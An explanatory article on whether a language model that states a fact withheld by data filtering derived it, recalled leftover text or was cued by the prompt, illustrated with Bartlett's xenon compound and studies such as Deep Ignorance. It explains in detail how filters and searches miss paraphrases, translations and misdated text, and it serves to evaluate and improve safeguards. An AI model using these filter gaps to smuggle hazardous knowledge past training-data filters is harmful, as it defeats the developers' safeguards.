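# How to tell whether a language model derived a withheld fact, recalled it or was led to it

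## What are the three explanations for a withheld fact appearing?

A withheld fact is one that developers tried to keep a language model from learning by removing statements of it from the training data. Developers mostly do this with hazardous knowledge, such as biology or chemistry that could help someone build a weapon, but the method works the same way on harmless subjects. Sometimes the trained model states the fact anyway. It may have worked the fact out from other things it learned (derivation), learned it from a passage the developers missed (recall), or been given the answer by the question itself (prompt leakage). Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how developers train a model and at what points a fact can enter.

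Training starts with pretraining. Developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Most of a model's knowledge of chemistry or history comes from this stage, as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Data filtering means deleting chosen documents or passages before pretraining, usually with keyword lists or a classifier, a smaller model that labels text. A model trained from scratch on the remainder is a filtered model. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). The main alternative is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Glarou and Jaggi note in *DETER* (2026) that further training can quickly undo unlearning. Filtering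 is harder to undo, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs and filtering errors among its limits, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) singles out the difficulty of getting good labels for so much text. Unwanted sentences often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that works on whole documents has to delete good text or let some bad text through.

After pretraining, developers post-train the model on example conversations, on ratings of its answers and, for reasoning models, on problems with checkable solutions. Filtering a fact out of the pretraining data doesn't remove it from this later data. To measure how much later training can restore, Glarou and Jaggi count how many tokens of medical text a filtered model needs before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

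Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can help. A single pass through the network produces one token and allows only a fixed amount of computation. Writing down a partial result lets the model build on it for as many steps as the problem needs. A model can therefore work out its answer in the trace, but it can also use the trace to justify an answer it had from the start, and the two kinds of trace may read alike.

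### The xenon example

The withheld fact in the running example is that xenon forms a compound with platinum hexafluoride (PtF6), a red gas. Xenon is a noble gas, and until 1962 most chemists believed that noble gases did not react. In *Noble-Gas Chemistry and The Periodic System of Mendeleev*, Bartlett attributes this belief partly to earlier failed experiments but mainly to the electronic theories of bonding, which treated the noble gases' electron arrangement as the ideal that other atoms approach.

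Neil Bartlett, a British chemist in Vancouver, inferred the fact before he tested it. Hunt (1983), in *Noble gas compounds*, tells the story largely in Bartlett's own words. Bartlett and his student Derek Lohmann had found that a red solid they were analysing was a salt of oxygen and platinum hexafluoride. The platinum hexafluoride had oxidised the oxygen molecule, taking an electron from it. Oxygen normally takes electrons from other substances, so platinum hexafluoride had to be an extraordinarily strong oxidiser. Bartlett briefly considered the noble gases in late 1961 but dropped the idea because he happened to remember helium's first ionisation energy (the energy needed to remove one electron), which is 2370 kJ/mol. In February 1962, while looking something up for a lecture, he noticed a textbook plot of ionisation energies. Xenon's was 1170 kJ/mol, slightly below the oxygen molecule's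 1176. He ordered some xenon and mixed it with platinum hexafluoride gas on the evening of 23 March. A yellow-orange solid formed at once.

The figures have changed slightly since Bartlett made his argument. In *On the Ionization Potential of Molecular Oxygen*, Samson and Gardner measured 12.071 electronvolts (eV) for the oxygen molecule, using xenon, at 12.130 eV, to calibrate their instrument. Xenon is therefore about 0.06 eV harder to ionise than the oxygen molecule, whereas by Bartlett's figures it was marginally easier. The difference is about half a percent either way, and his argument does not depend on which of the two is harder to ionise.

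The argument does need a second premise. When a gas gives up an electron to platinum hexafluoride and the resulting ions pack into a crystal, the energy change is roughly

ΔH = I − E − U

where I is the ionisation energy of the gas, E the energy released when platinum hexafluoride gains an electron, and U the energy released when the crystal forms. The reaction is favourable when ΔH is negative (ignoring entropy). Hunt puts U at about 500 kJ/mol for the oxygen salt, so E has to exceed 1176 − 500 = 676. Xenon ions are bigger, which weakens the crystal, and Bartlett estimated the loss at 42 kJ/mol at most. On those numbers xenon needs an E of up to 1170 − 458 = 712. The oxygen reaction had only guaranteed 676. His inference was a very good bet, then, and fell a little short of a proof. Later heat measurements put E at about 202 kcal/mol, or some 845 kJ/mol, which clears the bar easily.

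Bartlett wrote the product as a simple salt, Xe⁺[PtF6]⁻. The American Chemical Society's *Neil Bartlett and the Reactive Noble Gases* gives a later formula, [XeF]⁺[PtF5]⁻, and Bartlett reports that the product depends on how much xenon is present. The ionisation energies support the conclusion that xenon should react, but they aren't enough to derive the revised formula, so a test that asked for the formula would be testing a different fact from whether xenon reacts.

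### What would change the answer

The three explanations imply different results when someone changes the training data, the prompt or the premises. Recall means that the model produces the fact because training text stated it, whether or not the model repeats the wording. Passages that state the fact and survive the filter are called residual text, and a recalled answer disappears if the model is retrained with all of them deleted. Prompt leakage means that something in the question, answer options, feedback, tools or surrounding context points to the answer. Removing those cues removes the answer, even if the training data stays the same. Derivation means that the model reaches the fact from premises in a way that would work even if no training text had ever stated it. A derived answer remains after both deletions but changes when the premises change. For example, if the model is told to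 assume that xenon's ionisation energy is 15.8 eV, which is roughly argon's real value, sound reasoning should lead it to predict no reaction.

| Intervention | Recalled answer | Leaked answer | Derived answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all training text that states the fact, then retrain | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| Remove the cues from the prompt | Stays | Disappears | Stays |
| Change a premise | Stays | Stays, unless the change also alters the cue | Changes |

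These predictions are clear-cut only when the answer has a single cause. Suppose a model has read a stray sentence about Bartlett's compound and is also good enough at chemistry to infer it. The model would still give the answer if the sentence were deleted, so the answer would look derived, even though the model may originally have been repeating the sentence. Such deletions show what a model can do without the deleted text, but it is harder to establish whether the model derived the answer the first time.

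Each explanation calls for a different repair. If the model recalled the fact from text the filter missed, the developers need a better filter. If the prompt led the model to the fact, the filter may be fine and the evaluators need a better test. If the model derived the fact, no improvement in finding statements of it will stop that from happening. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering can keep a model ignorant of a proxy for biological-threat knowledge even under tampering, and hypothesizes that this works when the knowledge is precise and comes only from a small subset of the training documents. A derivable fact doesn't meet the second condition. Its premises may be in ordinary textbooks that nobody wants to delete, so developers can promise less on the basis of filtering.

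Suppose a filtered model writes this trace: "Platinum hexafluoride removes an electron from O2, which takes about 12.07 eV. Xenon's first ionisation energy is almost the same, about 12.13 eV. Platinum hexafluoride should therefore oxidise xenon and form a salt with it." The model could have derived this by connecting tables of ionisation energies with the paper on the oxygen salt, both of which the filter left in its training data. It could equally have recalled the argument. Popular accounts of the discovery usually give Bartlett's reasoning along with his result, so one biography that the filter missed would teach a model the premises, the conclusion and the step between them. If the trace put xenon's ionisation energy slightly below oxygen's, it would match the 1962 account better than modern measurements. That could be a sign of recall, though old data tables contain the same figure.

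Leakage could also produce the trace. A question that asks which noble gas Bartlett combined with platinum hexafluoride presupposes that one of them reacts, and a model that knows the ionisation energies can work out which. A prompt can also leak the fact more subtly, without mentioning a compound, by putting the two ionisation energies side by side and asking what follows. Choosing the right comparison was most of the discovery, and Bartlett's own first attempt failed because he compared the wrong gas. A model that is given the comparison only has to derive the last step.

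### Mixed cases

Most derivations begin with recall. A model may recall the ionisation energies it needs, just as Bartlett took his from a textbook. If it then works out the conclusion from them, that still counts as derivation, because it could do the same if every statement of the withheld fact were deleted. Researchers can choose to delete more than those statements, however. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a result together with its "forget-closure", which consists of its paraphrases, the intermediate results that entail it, and the chains of steps by which a model could rebuild it. The model would then have to re-derive the result from permitted axioms and tools, and a success would count only if nothing from the closure had leaked back. The paper reports no experiments. For xenon, the closure would plausibly include the oxygen salt, which would rule out Bartlett's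 route, so a model that still reached the answer would have found another one. A claim that a model derived a fact is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies what the model derived the fact from.

In the reverse mixture, the model recalls an answer first and justifies it afterwards. Nwadike and colleagues accept that a trace can be a rationalisation of this sort. They distinguish faithfulness, whether the trace reflects the information the model relied on, from validity, whether its steps are correct and consistent with one another. The xenon trace is a reasonable argument however it was produced, so the quality of its chemistry does not show how the model reached the answer. Nwadike and colleagues recommend treating an untested trace as only weak evidence of reasoning, but they reject the view that traces are worthless and want researchers to measure and improve their faithfulness.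 By the definitions above, an answer is still recalled if the model justifies it afterwards or retrieves it only after writing text that triggers the recall.

Some facts are not stated in any passage, but several passages hint at them. Walter Kossel suggested in 1916 that xenon fluorides might be possible, and Linus Pauling predicted in 1933 that xenon hexafluoride should exist. Later texts mention xenon difluoride as a reagent in making a cancer drug. A narrow filter aimed at the platinum compound would leave all these hints in place, along with decades of textbooks that suggest the opposite by calling xenon inert. A model might combine the hints during training and then give the answer immediately, with no visible steps. This counts as derivation because no text stated the fact, though it involves less reasoning than the word suggests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*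 notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that was seemingly absent from their training data. That knowledge could have come from scattered hints or from sentences that people overlooked.

### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish memorization, comprehension and reasoning. They define memorization as retrieving a previously seen text almost token for token, which typically fails when the wording changes much. Comprehension is a learned association that survives paraphrase but needs no explicit search through intermediate steps, so a simple division into memory and reasoning would miss it. Reasoning is a search from the concepts in the question to the concepts in the answer, in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on the results of earlier steps.

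Recall is wider than memorization in this sense. A model trained on ten different phrasings of the fact about Bartlett's compound may answer any rewording of the question without reproducing any of the ten. This is comprehension, but it is also recall, because training text stated the fact. Testing only for verbatim copying would miss it. Comprehension also includes cases that are not recall, such as a model that absorbed scattered hints and answers in one step, although no text stated the fact. Another of the paper's examples of comprehension is close to prompt leakage: the question is where Sammy would go to find people, one of the options is "populated areas", and the overlap in meaning can be enough to pick it. Comprehension thus contains cases of all three explanations, because Nwadike and colleagues sort answers by the kind of computation behind them, while the three explanations differ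 in where the information came from.

Their examples also show a limit on derivation. One test item asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing from a lack of evidence ("appeal to ignorance"), and they point out that a person who had never met the term could not usually derive it from the question. The same tends to be true of names and dates. A model that volunteers 23 March 1962 did not derive the date from ionisation energies, so the likely explanations are recall and leakage, and luck is much less likely.

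For derivable facts, the line between comprehension and reasoning matters less to developers than to people who study reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues imagine a model that has seen 10,000 school mathematics problems of one type and can solve the next by something like muscle memory, while a model that had seen only three might have to reason. Chemistry exercises on which substances take electrons from which others could have the same effect. A model trained on enough of them might get xenon right by habit. Developers would find this no easier to prevent than reasoning, because they would have to remove most of introductory chemistry from the training text.

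## Could the fact have survived in the training data?

Developers who suspect recall can start by searching the training data, if they still have it, for relevant text that the filter missed. But if the filter missed a sentence because it was unusually worded or in a foreign language, the search will often miss it for the same reason.

### How a document gets past a filter

Few developers have published enough detail for an outsider to follow a document through their filter. *Deep Ignorance* does provide that detail, for a two-stage filter intended to remove a proxy for biological-threat knowledge.

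The first stage checks documents against a list of keywords. To build the list, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers of the kind they wanted to filter out, then confirm that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A program counts the listed terms in every training document, and documents with too few go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small classifier, which reads each document in chunks and rejects it if any chunk scores above a threshold.

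The paper gives two versions of the cut-off between the stages. The method description and an appendix put it at two or more terms. But the sentence reporting that 91.58% of pretraining documents passed the first stage describes them as documents without "more than two" terms, which would let a document with exactly two through. The rule was probably "two or more", because the researchers also ran a stricter filter with no classifier, which according to the appendix rejects every document with two or more terms, and it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, exactly the share that did not pass the first stage. If so, documents with one listed term or none, about 375 million of the 410 million, got no further review.

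If developers made a list like this for the xenon fact, they would probably drop "xenon", because most pages that contain the word are about lamps or anaesthetics. They would keep "platinum hexafluoride". A retirement notice for a chemistry professor might mention that his colleague Neil Bartlett once got xenon to react with platinum hexafluoride. The notice would contain only one listed term, used once, so it would go into the training set without review.

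In tests on labelled documents, the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist caught about 98% of the unwanted ones. Most of those documents were scientific papers, or papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. One of the two test sets also included ordinary web pages, but the researchers drew these from pages the blocklist had already flagged for review, so the test gives little idea of how often the blocklist misses an unwanted web page. The researchers didn't measure accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. Instead, they inferred from the trained models' poor scores on biology questions that the filters had caught enough. That inference is reasonable for a broad subject, but it can't rule out that a statement of one particular fact survived.

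What a classifier misses also depends on the threshold developers set. When the researchers raised theirs from 0.0105 to 0.5, the share of documents removed from the annealing data (a final stretch of pretraining on higher-quality text) fell from 4.96% to 2.02%. But a low threshold can also remove harmless documents. At 0.0105, the filter removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament, presumably because it said that Covid-19 had forced the organisers to cancel the event.

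Even a few documents that slip past a filter can teach a model some of what the filter was meant to remove. In one experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering*, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on short stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish, while deliberately letting through a controlled share of the Spanish stories. With ordinary filtering, the model's errors on Spanish text dropped quickly once even a few stories got in. But any Spanish story teaches some Spanish, while only a few sentences anywhere teach that xenon reacts with platinum hexafluoride, so we can't infer from this experiment how many of those sentences a model would need to learn the fact.

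### Paraphrases, translations, wrong dates and later data

A sentence can state the fact without using any listed term: "In 1962 a chemist in Vancouver got the heaviest stable noble gas to give up an electron to a red vapour." A classifier that responds to meaning might catch this, but in a two-stage filter it runs only on documents that contain enough keywords.

Translation causes the same problem. The compound's German name, *Xenonhexafluoroplatinat*, doesn't match the English one, and a German account of Bartlett's experiment may contain no English keywords. A filter can also wrongly remove text that involves other languages. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers trained their classifier only on English text, and they suspected that this was why it removed some harmless translation exercises.

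Developers can also withhold a fact by date. If a model is trained only on text from before March 1962, its training data shouldn't mention Bartlett's compound. But a textbook from 1958 may carry a preface from 1970, and a library catalogue may list a reprint under its original year. Web page dates are no more reliable. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe collecting the training text for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, from pages that people had linked to on Reddit before the end of 2017. They relied on this cut-off to conclude that the questions of a reading test published later were not in the data. That conclusion is probably safe for a whole test, but it would be less safe for a single fact, because someone may have added a sentence to a page after it was linked and before it was downloaded.

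The fact can also come back after pretraining. Developers often have an existing model write the example conversations for post-training, and that model usually learned from unfiltered text. If they ask it for a thousand questions and answers about the periodic table, some of the answers will probably mention that xenon forms compounds, and one may name the compound Bartlett made. A search of only the pretraining data would miss these answers. When *Deep Ignorance* gave its models extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, it first ran the blocklist over the material to guard against this sort of leak.

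### Removing tokens instead of documents

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. A classifier flags the tokens to remove, and training leaves out only those, so developers could drop the sentence about xenon and keep the rest of the professor's retirement notice. The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology. They trained a series of 521-million-parameter models, filtering between 3% and 50% of the tokens, and found that for the same loss of medical knowledge, models consistently lost less knowledge of biology with token filtering than with document filtering.

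They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was around 30 times with document filtering and over 7,000 times with token removal. After token removal, then, the model predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

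The 7,000 figure comes from a version that replaces each labelled token with a placeholder. In a milder version, called loss masking, the model still reads the labelled tokens but isn't trained to predict them. This could let the model learn a withheld fact. Suppose the filter masks the sentence about xenon and platinum hexafluoride but leaves the next one, which says that textbooks then had to stop calling xenon inert. The model would learn to use the masked sentence to predict the next one. The researchers mention a similar worry, that masking may let a model form useful internal representations of the masked text.

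Even the larger slowdown is an average over many medical articles. A model can be very bad at medicine in general and still know one medical fact from a sentence the classifier failed to label.

### French in GPT-2 and translation in PaLM

The idea of token-level filtering comes partly from a surprising result with GPT-2. Radford and colleagues had removed non-English web pages from its training data, leaving about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They still tested the model on translation, giving it a few English sentences paired with their French versions and then a new sentence to translate. They scored the results in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It scored 11.5 from French into English,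 beating several systems that had learned to translate without paired sentences, although the best such system at the time scored 33.5.

The researchers then ran a language detector over the training data and found 10 megabytes of French, about one four-thousandth of the total. Much of the French they show appears within English pages. One news story quotes a Canadian politician's deleted post in French and then translates it. A filter that judges a page by its main language would keep that story. The researchers didn't retrain GPT-2 without the 10 megabytes, so they didn't show directly that it learned French from this text, but it is hard to see where else it could have learned French vocabulary.

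Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, ran the removal test on small versions of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. PaLM could translate even though its developers had not deliberately included translations in its training data, which did contain plenty of foreign-language text. To find out why, the researchers first used a program that labels the language of each token to flag every training passage with substantial stretches in both English and another language. These made up 1.4% of the passages. The researchers read 100 of the English–French ones and found translations in only 20. Many of the others cited foreign names and titles or had unrelated text in both languages on one page. The researchers then searched automatically for matching sentences and found more than 30 million translated pairs across 44 languages.

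Next they trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and replaced more and more of the foreign-language text. Examples built from the passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the training data. The scores below are average BLEU for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no sample translations in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
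|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Detected translations removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All detected bilingual text removed | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All detected non-English text removed | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The translations explain most of the smaller model's ability to translate. Removing them barely affected the larger model, which could still translate after the researchers had removed all the foreign-language text they could detect. Briakou and colleagues suggest that some foreign text probably slipped past the language detector, and that the larger model may also have made better use of similarities between languages, since its remaining ability appeared only in languages written in the Latin alphabet. The first explanation is close to recall and the second is closer to derivation, but the experiment can't separate them because nobody knows how much text slipped through. The result suggests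 that developers shouldn't assume a filter that kept a small model from learning something will do the same for a large one.

A model learns a skill like translation from many different sentences. A single fact has fewer sources, so a thorough search is more likely to find them all.

### Searching for the xenon fact

Developers who want to search for the xenon fact should first list the ways a text might refer to the compound. Besides "xenon hexafluoroplatinate", the list should include the formulas XePtF6 and Xe⁺[PtF6]⁻, the later formula [XeF]⁺[PtF5]⁻, versions with subscripts, names in other languages, misspellings, and descriptions such as "Bartlett's compound" or "the first noble gas compound". Developers can then search in four main ways.

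**Exact matching** looks for the same string of characters or words, usually an n-gram, which is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Radford and colleagues used it to check whether questions from their tests appeared in GPT-2's training data. They converted the text to lower case, removed the punctuation and stored every run of eight tokens in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that isn't there. They kept the false positive rate below one in 100 million. Someone still has to read each match, because it may be spurious or may not reveal the answer. In one test of 273 puzzles, ten shared an eight-token run with the training data. Two of those matches were spurious, and in only one did the surrounding text give away the answer.

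For the xenon fact, names and formulas make better search strings than eight-token runs, because nobody knows in advance how an author worded it. Normalising the text, which includes stripping punctuation, makes formulas easier to match by turning Xe⁺[PtF6]⁻ into "xe ptf6". Searching for "platinum hexafluoride" alone would also return pages about the oxygen salt, which someone would have to read.

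**Fuzzy matching** tolerates small differences. A common method, MinHash, starts by treating each document as a set of short n-grams. The similarity of two documents A and B is the share of their n-grams that they have in common:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so a program applies a hash function, which turns each n-gram into a number that looks random, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals J. Repeating this with a few hundred hash functions gives each document a short list of numbers, and the share that match between two lists is a good estimate of J. A second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, sorts the lists into groups so that the program compares only likely matches.

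This kind of fuzzy matching works well for finding near-copies of an encyclopedia article about Bartlett, but badly for finding a stray sentence. If the query sentence has 10 n-grams and the page that contains it has 2,000, their Jaccard similarity is at most 0.5%, so developers have to cut documents into short passages first. Fuzzy matching also depends on shared wording. Liu (2025) makes this point about MinHash in the slides for a conference talk, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, and asks how a search should handle paraphrases and translations into Chinese.

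**Embedding search** handles both better. A separate model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The developers embed a statement of the fact and each sentence of the training data, then read the sentences whose embeddings are closest to the statement's. Briakou and colleagues found their translated pairs this way, using a model that gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. The results depend heavily on the similarity cut-off. Their strictest setting yielded about 550,000 French–English pairs and their loosest about 9 million. They tested their choice of cut-off by training translation systems on the pairs. Developers looking for the xenon fact could test theirs by planting a few dozen paraphrases and translations of it in the data and counting how many the search finds.

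Embedding search may also place a sentence saying that xenon does *not* react with platinum hexafluoride very close to one saying that it does, so someone has to read the results. The search is also too expensive to run on trillions of tokens, according to Liu. To reduce the expense, Briakou and colleagues embedded only sentences from passages already flagged as bilingual. Developers could similarly embed only passages that mention a noble gas or a platinum compound, but they would miss any passage that names neither.

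**Model-judged search** uses a language model to read each passage and judge whether it states the fact. It can handle paraphrase, negation and unusual descriptions, but it takes the most compute per passage. *Deep Ignorance* used Llama 3.3 70B to label about 75,000 web pages for training and testing its filter, but the study's pretraining data contained more than 5,000 times as many documents. Model-judged search therefore makes most sense as a last step, applied to every passage found by searches that need less compute.

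The judge also needs a definition of the fact. "Noble gas compounds have been known since 1962" does not state that xenon reacts with platinum hexafluoride, although it makes the reaction much easier to guess. A catalogue entry for xenon difluoride is an even weaker hint. Developers have to decide beforehand which of these count as stating the fact, or they will be tempted to choose whichever definition gives the answer they want.

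### What n-gram matching misses

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) tests how well n-gram matching identifies the text a model learned from. It counts a text as a member of the training data if the text shares at least one n-gram with any training document. This definition is broad, and varying n lets it cover most of the definitions in use. The developers of Llama 3, for example, checked for overlaps of eight tokens.

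The researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They then took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and identified the texts for which it produced the other 25 exactly. They deleted these texts from the training data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed about 40% of the texts word for word. When they also deleted passages that shared a shorter n-gram with these texts, the figure fell to about 1%.

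Most of the 40% came from text that exact deletion had missed, such as near-copies and shorter overlapping passages. A copy that differs in one token survives an exact filter, and a model can learn nearly as much from it. The model could complete other texts without any residual copy because they were predictable. Given "Part I, Part II, Part III", a model that has never seen the list will continue with "Part IV". Completing such a pattern resembles a very simple derivation.

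In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues altered passages a model had never seen by cutting them into pieces, replacing random tokens and switching letters between upper and lower case. None of the altered versions shared an n-gram with the original. After a few steps of further training on them, the model could reproduce the original passage. Ordinary text doesn't look like this, although badly scanned journal pages might come close. The experiment mainly shows that a developer could truthfully report no n-gram overlap and still have trained the model on the passage.

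The 1% figure should not reassure anyone who is looking for a fact, because it counts only verbatim copying, and a model can recall a fact without copying the wording. For example, "xenon reacts with platinum hexafluoride to form a solid" and "when Bartlett mixed xenon and platinum hexafluoride, a solid formed" describe the same reaction, but the longest runs they share are two words long. A search for five-word overlaps would miss the connection, while a search for two-word overlaps would return every page about platinum hexafluoride and most pages about solids.

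### How much a clean search rules out

If 10,000 documents state the fact and the filter catches 99% of them, 100 remain, and these may be hard to find by searching. Suppose 9,900 of the documents are ordinary English pages, of which the filter catches 99.9%, and 100 are in other languages, of which it catches 10%. The filter still catches 99% overall, but about 90 of the 100 remaining documents are in other languages, and a search with English keywords will miss nearly all of them. A second filter that also catches 99% may miss the same documents, so it would reduce the 100 to one only if the two filters made unrelated mistakes.

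The second sum concerns spot checks. Suppose the training data contains a billion documents, and the developers read a random sample of 10,000 and find no statement of the fact. If a share p of all the documents states it, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p) to the power of 10,000. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this satisfies

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.0003. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 300,000 documents. This assumes that the readers recognise every statement of the fact. If they would notice only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 375,000.

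So the developers can infer almost nothing about the 100 documents in the first sum from a clean sample of this size. If 100 such documents were scattered among a billion, the sample would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing any. The developers would have to read nearly 30 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

They can get a much tighter bound by sampling only documents that are likely to contain the fact. If 200,000 documents mention xenon and the fact appears in none of a random sample of 10,000 of them, the bound falls to about 60 documents. A model judge could read all 200,000. The fact could then survive only in documents the judge misread or in ones that never call xenon by a name on the list.

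The strength of the evidence from a search that finds nothing depends on which data the developers searched and how. A full exact search of all the training data, including the post-training data, can show that none of the listed names and formulas appears in it. If fuzzy, embedding and model-judged searches also find nothing, the data is less likely to contain a paraphrase or translation of the fact. Developers can roughly estimate how much less likely by planting test sentences in the data and checking how many the searches find. If the model gives the answer even though all these searches found nothing, derivation and prompt leakage become more plausible explanations. Recall remains possible, because no search can rule out a wording that it would miss.

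Finding the fact in the training data doesn't prove that the model recalled it either, because a model trained on hundreds of billions of words may not retain a fact about Bartlett's compound that appeared in only one sentence.

People outside the company that built a model usually can't run these searches. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared in 2025, several leading developers had said publicly that they filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, but according to the paper, none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

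## Can tests on the finished model show that it stores the fact?

A search of the training data can miss an oddly worded sentence, and outsiders usually don't have that data. Testing the finished model avoids both problems. Most of the tests come from research on benchmark contamination, which happens when a model has already seen a benchmark's questions in training. Researchers designed them to detect whether a model has seen a particular text or set of texts, so using them on a withheld fact takes care.

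### Membership inference

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested it on classifiers built with commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. The researchers trained a second model to detect how a classifier's predictions differ between records it had trained on and other records.

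For language models, the simplest version uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains, a text with a low loss is on average more likely to be one of them. The tester needs the text and the probability the model gives to each of its tokens. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the tester concludes that the model trained on it if

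−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < τ

The left side is the average loss, and τ is a threshold the tester chooses. A variant called Min-K% averages over only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom 5%, because most words in a sentence are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen the sentence. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05. The average loss is 0.96. If the model had trained on the sentence and gave the last token 0.5 instead, the average would fall to 0.38. The loss on the least likely token would fall from 3.0 to 0.7.

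Neither plain loss nor Min-K% is very accurate. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 13 models with known training data, scoring whole datasets. Plain loss had an AUC of 75.7% and Min-K% had 78.5%. The AUC is the chance that a random dataset the model was trained on gets a more suspicious score than a random one it wasn't trained on, so guessing would give 50%.

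A model that can work out the chemistry will assign a fairly high probability to the sentence "Xenon reacts with platinum hexafluoride" even if the sentence wasn't in its training data, so a low loss could come from recall or from derivation. Testers would do better with a long passage whose wording can't be predicted from chemistry, such as a paragraph from a biography of Bartlett.

### Completing half-shown passages

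In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could complete published maths problems from their opening words. One problem is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The researchers cut it off before the 2²⁴. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it, while Meta's Llama 3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors. The opening words don't indicate the number 2²⁴, so Qwen could hardly have derived it from them.

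This test requires only the original text and the ability to prompt the model. Its strict form counts a completion only if it matches the original exactly. The table gives the share of exact matches on MATH-500, a widely available set of 500 problems, and on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was new when the researchers used it.

| Problem set | Share of problem shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
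|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| MATH-500 | 60% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500 | 40% | 39.2% | 0.6% |
| LiveMathBench | 80% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both models completed 5% of the new problems when they saw the first 80% of each, presumably because the end of a problem is sometimes easy to guess. Guessing can't explain Qwen's results on the older set. These figures don't give the test's error rate, because nobody can check whether it was right about each problem without Qwen's training data, which Alibaba has not published.

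Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each, against 2.4% for Llama. Some of Qwen's answers came with coherent working. Even a skilled mathematician could not produce that from a partial question without having met the problem before, so good working doesn't rule out memory. To check whether Qwen was simply better at maths, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems. Further training with random rewards had raised Qwen's MATH-500 score but did not reliably improve its results on the new problems. They concluded that the training had mainly helped Qwen retrieve remembered answers.

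For xenon, a tester could take an account of Bartlett's experiment and cut it just before a detail that can't be worked out from the chemistry, such as the date or the name of his student. A model that continues with the right date and name has probably seen some account of the experiment, while one that continues only with a reaction may have inferred it. Failure to complete the passage is weak evidence against recall, because a model can recall a fact without remembering the wording.

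### Picking out the original wording

A model may recognise a passage that it can't reproduce. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) tests for recognition with multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the original passage, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of these". The tester needs only the model's choice of letter, not token probabilities.

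Models also choose some letters more often than others, so the researchers first run the quiz with no originals in it. On 100 passages from a set of news articles, GPT-4 chose option A 29 times, "none of these" 71 times and B, C or D never. Putting the originals at A would have exaggerated the contamination. With the originals at B, C and D in turn, GPT-4 picked 88, 80 and 75 of them. The highest figure, 88%, is the upper estimate of the share of passages the model has seen. For the lower estimate, the researchers adjust that figure for how often the model chose the same letter when no original was there.

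To measure the quiz's accuracy, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets too recent to have been in their earlier training. When all 100 quiz passages came from those examples, the models picked out 70 to 87 of them. When none did, they picked out 2 to 5. When half did, the quiz's estimate was 47% to 49%.

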